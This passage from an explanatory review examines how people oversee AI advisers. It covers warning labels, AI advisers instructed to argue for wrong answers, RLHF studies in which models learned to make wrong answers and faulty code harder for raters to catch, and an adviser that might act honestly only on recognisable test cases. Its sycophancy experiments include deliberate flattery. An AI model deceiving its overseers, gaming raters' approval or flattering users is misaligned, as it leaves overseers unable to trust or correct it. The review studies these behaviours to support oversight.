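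DiGiuseppe and Robison used only factual information and real photographs in their warnings, but the warnings still made people less willing to accept a correction from an AI instructed to be truthful. Anyone who wanted an overseer to ignore an honest adviser could do the same by pointing out a real connection that had no bearing on the advice. Li Si's warning about Han Fei's family ties worked in much the same way.

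The transcripts are also a reason not to treat arguing back as a sign of good judgement. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and became more argumentative, much as they did after seeing the instructions in the British experiment, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study they were defending a mistake.

Labels on news headlines can cause the same problem. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers doubted labelled headlines, even true ones and ones written by humans, because they assumed that an AI had written them entirely.

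Teaching people how AI works might do more than a warning to help them discriminate, but the evidence is thin. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people spend about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the better of two replies, and learned how models can persuade and manipulate. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Afterwards an AI asked each participant to donate to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

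The odds that the AI succeeded were 42% lower after the training. With only 274 participants, this result was barely statistically significant, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that no money would leave their accounts. The AI succeeded less often with the charity appeal as well as the scam, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have produced general resistance, although trained participants rated the hotel adviser as more truthful than other participants did. Trained participants also rated their understanding of AI more highly, but this did not explain the resistance.

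Sagarin and colleagues got clearer results by training students with advertisements, perhaps because the training gave the students something specific to check. An overseer who is warned that an AI may be selective still does not know which of its claims to doubt.

A quiz with known answers, like the one Liu and colleagues used, could measure discernment directly. Researchers would show a warning to half the participants and compare how often each group followed correct and incorrect advice. Suppose people without a warning followed 90 of 100 correct recommendations and 45 of 100 incorrect ones. If those who saw the warning followed 85 and 30, it would have prevented 15 mistakes and caused 5. If they followed 75 and 35, it would have prevented 10 mistakes and caused 15. None of the studies of warnings described here made this comparison.

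The right discount also depends on the adviser. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for false theories as against them, so removing half the effect would not have been enough. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI argued honestly for the expert view, so even a 28% discount was probably too much.

### Warnings at work

All of these experiments tested a warning or label for a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a notice may have less effect as people get used to it. One in five participants could not correctly recall the British notice by the end of the survey, and an engineer who reads an AI adviser's reports under the same banner every day could stop noticing the banner within a week. A general warning may lose its effect especially quickly because it applies equally to every AI system every day.

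The adviser may also adjust to the warning, like the human advisers who exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr withheld from their chatbot which notice a participant had seen, so they could isolate the effect on the listener. In ordinary use, an AI adviser might have information that its overseer has read a warning and change its approach, for instance by conceding a few minor points to appear balanced.

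Disclosure also depends on someone reporting the AI's aim honestly. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them. A campaign therefore has a reason to reveal as little as it can. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be compulsory and open to audit. They point to the EU's Regulation 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must also explain the main reasons for their choice. These rules do not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the same approach could be applied to them.

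An audit would still not help if the developer does not know what the AI is aiming for. Suppose a company instructs its AI adviser to recommend only safe changes to a program, but in training the adviser has learned to seek approval for its changes whether or not they are safe. If the company published its full instructions, the overseer would learn nothing about this aim and might become less careful, because the instructions look harmless. The British notice worked because the chatbot's instructions matched what it was doing.

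A general warning does not have this weakness, since nobody has to know the adviser's aim to give it. Orchinik and Rand's result is encouraging because the warning worked about as well without the AI's instructions as with them. But in their experiments the AI really was arguing for one side every time. If most of an adviser's recommendations are honest, a permanent warning could make the overseer reject good advice more often than it prevents mistakes. A second AI system that points out persuasion tactics as they appear could at least vary its warnings with what the adviser writes.

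## Advisers that are always wrong, and raters who cannot check

An overseer who remembers which recommendations turned out to be wrong can discount only the advisers with bad records, whereas a permanent warning applies to every adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people do this with AI, using four experiments with advisers that were right every time, half the time or never. Some participants received ground-truth feedback, learning soon after each decision whether the advice was correct.

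### One trial from start to finish

Each participant first worked alone through 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They chose between two answers to each question and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, when is it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9, but many people think of day 5. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

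Suppose a student chose day 9 with 90% confidence and has the adviser that is always wrong. The student starts a chat with "an advisor", which is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model has been told to argue for day 5 as persuasively as possible and is allowed to invent facts. The researchers have warned the student that the adviser may not always be correct, but not that it has to defend an assigned answer. The chat can last five minutes, though most students finished in one or two. The student then answers the question again, rates their confidence again and gives a reason. Students in the feedback group then see the correct answer.

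In the first experiment, the first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered the participant's two most confident correct answers and two most confident wrong answers. An always-wrong adviser therefore argued for the two wrong answers and against the two correct ones. Participants given feedback could see that the adviser had been wrong all four times, while their own first answers had been wrong only twice.

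In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's answer, whatever its record. Someone who had concluded that the adviser was always wrong should have kept their own answer, since there were only two options and the adviser was against the other one being wrong. Jones and colleagues counted how many participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer. Some people would switch by chance, so the researchers compared the count with this baseline:

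chance of switching anyway = (1 − confidence in the first answer) ÷ 2

The rate of switching by chance ranges from zero for a person who is certain to half for a person with no confidence. In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant was very unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a chance baseline of about 40%.

### What feedback changed

The table shows how many participants chose the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation. The first experiment had 123 participants and the second had 128. The third had 420, about half of whom talked to an adviser. All the participants were students.

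| Experiment | Confidence beforehand | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the adviser's last answer was correct for about half of the participants, so accepting it was not always a mistake. The third experiment was a harder test of the adviser's persuasiveness, because the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Software also randomly chose which students received feedback, which rules out differences between their students as the reason the first two experiments differed.

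Students clearly distinguished good advisers from bad ones only when they received feedback. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance, so it does not mean that students preferred the adviser that had misled them.

Even with feedback, an adviser's bad record gave students only limited protection. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61% of students after four straight errors, well above the 40% expected by chance. Students resisted it much better when they were already sure of the answer, but people usually ask for advice because they are unsure.

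Students without feedback resisted many of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser arguing against them succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students who had resisted a false claim were no warier of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They had some reason to doubt their own answers, because the researchers had picked questions on which half of the students' most confident answers were wrong. The quiz takers who grew harder to persuade over ten rounds could rely more on what they knew.

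In the third experiment, other students saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an adviser that had always been right and 6% followed one from an adviser that had always been wrong. Compared with these hints, the AI's arguments made students more likely to follow it, whatever its record. But the arguments also helped students judge the answer, so reading only the recommendation has a drawback. Without feedback, students who saw only hints followed those that contradicted their first answer about as often when the hints were wrong (32%) as when they were right (25%).

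Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the second experiment, students who never received feedback followed every adviser about as often as students in the first experiment followed one with a perfect record. But some results suggest that trust can also grow. In the third experiment, 67% of students who knew that the adviser had been right four times gave up a correct answer to follow its advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. If that gap is real, telling people that an adviser was right makes them more likely to follow its first bad advice.

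### Human advisers with the same record

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. The participants were American adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser and argued for assigned answers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. In the first four conversations, the advisers were right either every time or half the time.

A good record helped the AI far more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was also more persuasive in the first conversation, before it had any record. When it disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers.

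One explanation is that the human advisers often couldn't explain why their answer was right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a correct answer, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. A participant who hears this and then learns that the adviser had the right answer may think the adviser was lucky. People may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so give more weight to its track record.

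Human advisers were worse at defending wrong answers than right ones. In the last conversation they won 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI won 78% and 63%. The AI's 15-point gap could be due to chance. Human advisers did especially badly with wrong answers they had rejected at the start, winning 26% of the time, compared with 43% for wrong answers they had originally chosen. Many people may find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. If so, listeners get some protection from human liars that they would not get from an AI that can argue fluently for either side.

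### Mistaken or instructed to mislead

After the first experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely the adviser was to have made honest errors, and how likely it was to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers. The always-wrong adviser averaged 5.7 and 5.9, so the students could tell that something was wrong but not whether the cause was honest error or instructions. The two ratings were also nearly equal for the other advisers.

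The students did have some evidence. An adviser guessing between two answers would be wrong four times in a row only one time in 16, while an adviser told to mislead would be wrong every time. But an honest adviser could also be wrong repeatedly on questions with tempting wrong answers, as the students were.

If an adviser makes honest mistakes about probability, an overseer can check its work on probability and rely on it elsewhere. But if the adviser is working against the overseer, its good work on other subjects may be no reason to trust it. Jones and colleagues warn that people could mistake signs of misalignment for naive errors and respond with too little caution.

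The researchers also ran exploratory analyses, which were not preregistered, on all 3,563 conversations. When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference. In the first three experiments, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, were slightly harder to persuade, with the AI's success rate falling by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in score. Students who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no more resistant.

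All of these figures come from participants who had five short chats in one sitting and earned nothing for accuracy. Three of the four experiments used students at a single American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, conceded in 54% of conversations when it had to defend day 5 in the sourdough question. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question and some others that caused trouble. People using newer models may therefore see fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

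The advisers were also deceptive because the researchers had told them to be. An ordinary AI adviser is right most of the time, which makes its failures harder to learn from. Suppose an overseer expects an adviser to be right 99% of the time, but it is right only 95% of the time. The overseer would need to see about 73 outcomes, on average, before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

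### Training an AI on its raters' approval

People who rate AI answers often cannot find out whether they judged correctly, and their ratings can shape the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose an AI gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65 in total. If training raises the number of right answers to 60, raters will approve 70. They will also approve 70, and the AI will earn the same reward, if it gets no more answers right but makes its wrong ones convincing enough for raters to approve half of them.

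In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small models, now long out of date, on two tasks. In one, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They had the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other task, the AI wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases.

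The raters did not know whether an answer came from the AI before or after RLHF. The researchers knew which answers were correct and paid raters more for accurate judgements.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41% | 65% | 43%, 59% |
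| Questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% | 41%, 48% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% | 31%, 46% |

The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, although the AI was hardly more accurate. The raters were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones.

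The AI's wrong answers had become harder to catch. Its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and the evidence it invented was more plausible. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the AI when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this method because raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests. After training, some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. The code was also more tangled, so raters could not easily find the fault by reading it. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the AI became more accurate and its errors misled raters far less often.

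Later work has undermined part of this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the original training code cut each passage to a small fragment, leaving an estimated 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, among other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%.

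Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human ratings. They found that text was cut off less severely in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit. Wen and colleagues defended the restricted reward model as realistic, since raters in a hurry can't check a long article either, but that does not explain why the AI had to answer questions about passages it could not see.

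The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is better evidence about the raters, because careful people given three minutes and a plausible argument accepted most of the wrong answers. Together, the two papers also suggest that training improves accuracy when the reward depends on the truth, but may otherwise improve only presentation.

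### Physicians given faulty advice

Professionals with relevant training might do better than students and hired raters. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half received sound recommendations throughout. For the others, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

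Other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice. They were free to ignore the AI. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of each group consulted it.

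The average probably understates the harm from faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole difference came from the three with faulty advice, where it would have been about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

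Experience seems to protect raters only partly from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. As with the students, the bad advice followed a run of good advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

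Unlike the previous two studies, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave doctors a series of outcomes to learn from. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

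The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving averages of 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Feedback failed here partly because the physicians' own decisions affected it. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, so the labels would look right. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, about 70% of whom would recover in both groups (19 of 27 and 12 of 17).

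In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others. Vinas and colleagues caution that their task was artificial. In practice, doctors know far more about their patients and have good reason to follow classification systems that other people have tested. The experiments still show that prompt feedback is not enough if overseers have to work out for themselves what it implies about the adviser.

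### Which oversight tasks supply feedback

Jones and colleagues' participants had unusually good feedback, because they saw the correct answer after every decision. Some oversight work offers feedback that is almost as good. An overseer can check a calculation by a second method, look up a quotation, or compare a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand with the actual figure. Programs are easy to test too, but if the tests cover only simple cases, the overseer may approve faulty code, as Wen and colleagues' raters did.

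Feedback on much other advice is slow or unclear. Someone who follows financial or dietary advice may wait years for the result. A business decision can fail because of a recession rather than bad advice, and many historical, political and personal questions never get a settled answer. An overseer who uses AI for such work is closer to the students without feedback, who followed an always-wrong adviser as readily as an always-right one.

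An overseer who reviews an AI's changes to software can get misleading feedback. The overseer soon notices a change that crashes the program, but a program with a hidden security flaw runs normally, so the overseer may count the approval as a success. The overseer also never learns whether the rejected changes would have worked. A long run of apparently good outcomes can therefore build trust in an adviser whose worst mistakes are still undiscovered.

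An organisation can create some of the missing feedback by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows and showing the overseer each answer after they decide. At ten such cases a week, collecting the 73 outcomes in the earlier example would take a little over seven weeks. But the record would be misleading if the adviser could recognise the test cases and gave honest advice only on those.

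## Flattery from AI systems

An overseer can spot a compliment without a record of past outcomes, so watching for flattery might work on subjects where overseers never learn whether the advice was right. But the chief executives in Park and colleagues' survey accurately counted the compliments they received, and those who were flattered more were still more overconfident. Being able to recognise flattery may therefore not be enough to resist it.

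### Two attitudes to one leaflet

*Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) used a department store leaflet that praised its readers' sense of style, although its writer could not have known anything about them. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the praise as flattery meant to sell clothes.

Chan and Sengupta theorise that people can hold two attitudes to the same thing at once. The implicit attitude is automatic, and here it comes from the pleasure of the compliment. The explicit attitude is the considered one they reach after allowing for the store's motive. To measure the two separately, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds per question about the store and let others take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably, according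 to a summary by the researchers' university, HKUST (2010).

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no compliments. Among those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta attribute the difference to the considered judgement becoming harder to recall while the automatic liking remained. Bad news about the store, such as high prices, also lowered the explicit attitude but not the implicit one. The flattery had less effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities.

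Some of this evidence comes from small samples, including one study of 55 students, and an answer given in five seconds may reflect carelessness rather than what a person really thinks. The coupon result is harder to dismiss. An overseer who discounts an adviser's compliments could still favour that adviser a few days later.

### How often AI systems take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts warrant. It is hard to measure in personal advice, where there may be no agreed facts about who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, therefore compared AI replies with human ones. They collected questions from people seeking advice and calculated how often the replies approved of what the person had done:

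endorsement rate = approving replies ÷ (approving replies + disapproving replies)

In the *Science* version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The calculation leaves out replies that took no clear position. The human replies were mostly popular Reddit comments, whose writers may be blunter than a friend would be. Newer models have since replaced the 11 in the study.

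Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether they were at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park after finding no bins. Readers replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

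The 51% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared about half of the writers. The researchers used only posts in which readers had blamed the writer, so every mistake counted as sycophancy. A fairer test would describe each dispute from both sides, as later researchers did.

### The flatterer that seemed objective

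To find out how agreement affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round conversation with GPT-4o. A typical conflict was going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable in half the conversations, and as unreasonable and unacceptable in the rest.

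Participants who talked to the agreeing version rated their own behaviour as more right by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale, or about 25%. They were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change, possibly because the agreeing version seldom mentioned how the other person might see things. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

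The other version disagreed with users, and no group went without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery. People who talked to nobody might have felt just as sure they were right as those who talked to the agreeing version. The agreeing version was realistic, though, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of the users' behaviour about as often when given the same conversations.

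Participants also wrote down their impressions of the AI. Of those who had talked to the agreeing version, 7% described it as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disagreeing one. These figures include only people who happened to mention it, so the views of the others are unknown. But they fit a common reason for asking a chatbot about a quarrel, which is the belief that it is impartial. One user quoted in The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) trusted its answers because they were "based on analysis and data, not human emotions".

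*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that measured perceived bias. Participants discussed a political issue, such as gun control, with a chatbot instructed to either validate or challenge their view. They considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. The validating chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one made them less extreme and less certain. People seem to have treated disagreement as the sign of bias, which would leave them unguarded against an adviser that agrees with them.

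*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment, in which some chatbots gave facts about the issue and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason that people enjoyed the conversation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes to this system, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. An overseer who learns to ignore compliments such as "great question" may therefore still be influenced by biased information, which has the larger effect on attitudes.

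### A perfect reasoner with an agreeable helper

One-sided facts can mislead even somebody who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) showed this with a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. In the paper's version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the helper offers 8-10-12 as another example. This is a genuine example of the true rule, but it also fits the guess, so the player gets no hint that the guess is too narrow.

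Suppose the player considers only the narrow and broad rules and thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that one in ten random examples of the broad rule would go up by two (the real figure is much lower). A random example is then ten times as likely to go up by two under the narrow rule, a likelihood ratio of 10. A player who believes that the helper picks examples at random should become 91% confident in the narrow rule after one such example and 99% after two. But a helper that picks examples to fit the player's guess would offer 8-10-12 under either rule, so the true ratio is 1 and the player's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

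Batista and Griffiths proved that a group of such reasoners makes no progress on average, even as its members grow more certain. Imagine 100 players, half of whom guess each rule:

- The 50 who guess the narrow rule all see an example that goes up by two, and become 91% confident in that rule.
- The 50 who guess the broad rule see random even numbers. Five of them happen to get an example that goes up by two and also become 91% confident in the narrow rule. The other 45 see an example that rules it out.

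Average confidence in the narrow rule is now 50% (55 × 91% ÷ 100), the same as at the start. If the helper had shown all 100 players random examples of the true rule, the average would have fallen to 9%.

The player needs to doubt how the helper chose the examples, because doubting the guess itself only delays the error. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another mathematical model in which false confidence grows however sceptical the user is at first. In the example above, a player who starts with odds of 1 to 100 against the narrow rule reaches 100 to 1 in its favour after four fitting examples.

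Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1, which chose its examples in one of five ways.

| How the AI chose its examples | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about examples, but told to praise the player | 11.8% |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

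The ordinary model did as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess. Players' confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary model and by 10 with the confirming one, but fell by 57 with random examples. The size of that fall is less certain because the random group lost the most people before the final confidence rating. The difference in success between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance, but the gap between the ordinary model and random examples is much too large for that.

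### When agreement does less harm

The players in the guessing game had only the information the AI gave them, so when it chose examples to fit their guess, they saw no evidence against that guess. Most advice is more mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to an AI for about three minutes.

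The AI was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. For example, if people who leaned towards generosity would have sent $1.80 on average without the AI and the others $0.60, talking to it would tend to narrow that gap. Averaged over the 30 decisions, the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

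This is probably because the other 38% of the considerations included some that people had overlooked. The conversations also made people's choices somewhat more accurate on problems with a right answer. The benefit shrank when the researchers instructed the AI to make participants feel confident in their leaning. Even this sycophantic version left choices about as far apart as when people decided alone, with no detectable increase. Conlon and Schwardmann add that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard chatbots, only from some that were instructed to agree or disagree.

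Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that flattery had little effect on how often people changed their minds. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas, ranging from an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement to a strongly sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the AI's answers. They also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas.

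| Persona | Answers correct after repeated challenges | Discussions in which people changed their opinion | Discussions in which people became less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The third column counts changes in either direction, so it would look the same if one persona made people more extreme and another made them more moderate. This may have happened, since opinions grew stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and 26% to 28% with the others. The study also had too few people to detect small differences. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the personas, and the final drafts did not differ detectably in quality either.

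Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it.

### People who notice

Some users recognise flattery from AI. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users complained that replies opened with praise whatever they had asked. One user, who relied on ChatGPT to plan a start-up, tested it by suggesting business ideas with obvious flaws, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person, compared ChatGPT's answer with another AI system's, or noticed that its answers changed with the wording of the question. People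 who had noticed nothing would have had little reason to post, so the study can't show how common such vigilance is.

People sometimes welcome flattery even when they recognise it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often saying that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic AI kept rating it as more helpful than users of the other versions rated theirs, and they increasingly felt that it understood them.

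*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) most directly tests whether awareness protects people. Labels that warned users about sycophancy changed how they saw the AI and made them less dependent on it, but the AI influenced them as much as before. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta's shoppers saw through the leaflet and still came to prefer the store.

Warnings about political persuasion worked much better, roughly halving the effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. One possible reason is that people resisted those chatbots by thinking of objections, which is usually easy to do with an opponent's case. Resisting flattery this way is harder because people have to argue against themselves.

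### Flattery without a motive

A wary ruler can ask what a courtier hopes to gain by flattery, but that question may have no answer for an AI system, because its agreement can be a by-product of training on people's approval.

Suppose a person is proud of a business plan, and raters compare two equally well-written replies, one agreeing that the plan is good and the other pointing out a flaw. If raters prefer the agreeable reply 55 times out of 100, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement slightly higher. Because agreement has a small advantage every time, training can turn a 55% preference into agreement in nearly every such case. This can happen even if nobody wanted the model to flatter people, and the raters may not know that agreement swayed them. In practice, developers also reward other qualities and limit how far training can change the model, so the effect is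 usually weaker.

Ratings favoured agreement in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain. Cheng and colleagues think training on such ratings has probably already changed how models behave. Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes. A model may treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, or continue the conversation in a way that fits what the user has written. Their experiment can't distinguish these causes from the effect of training on approval.

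People's taste for agreement also has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated neither sycophantic persona significantly higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Training on approval may therefore make models only as agreeable as users like, though that can still be too agreeable for good advice.

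Developers profit when users are pleased, so they have a commercial motive to let AI systems flatter. Because that motive applies to every user and every question, it doesn't help an overseer decide which compliments to discount. An AI with an aim of its own could also flatter deliberately. In Jones and colleagues' quiz, the advisers succeeded more often when they opened with flattery. An overseer used to harmless compliments from AI systems would have trouble distinguishing them from deliberate flattery.

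### Plutarch's test on a chatbot

Plutarch advised reversing one's stated opinion to see whether the other person follows. The test doesn't require finding a motive, and it is easier to use on a chatbot than on a courtier because the overseer can state the opposite view in a new conversation, where the chatbot has no record of the first, and compare the two replies.

Naveed and Fain ran a version of this test with poems, arguments and pieces of mathematics. They asked for feedback on each piece, first without saying what the user thought of it and then after adding that the user really liked or disliked it. If these remarks had made no difference, the second reply would have been more positive about half the time. With the ordinary model, it was more positive in 95% of comparisons when the user liked the piece and in 2% when the user disliked it. Even with the objective persona, the figures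 were 65% and 7%.

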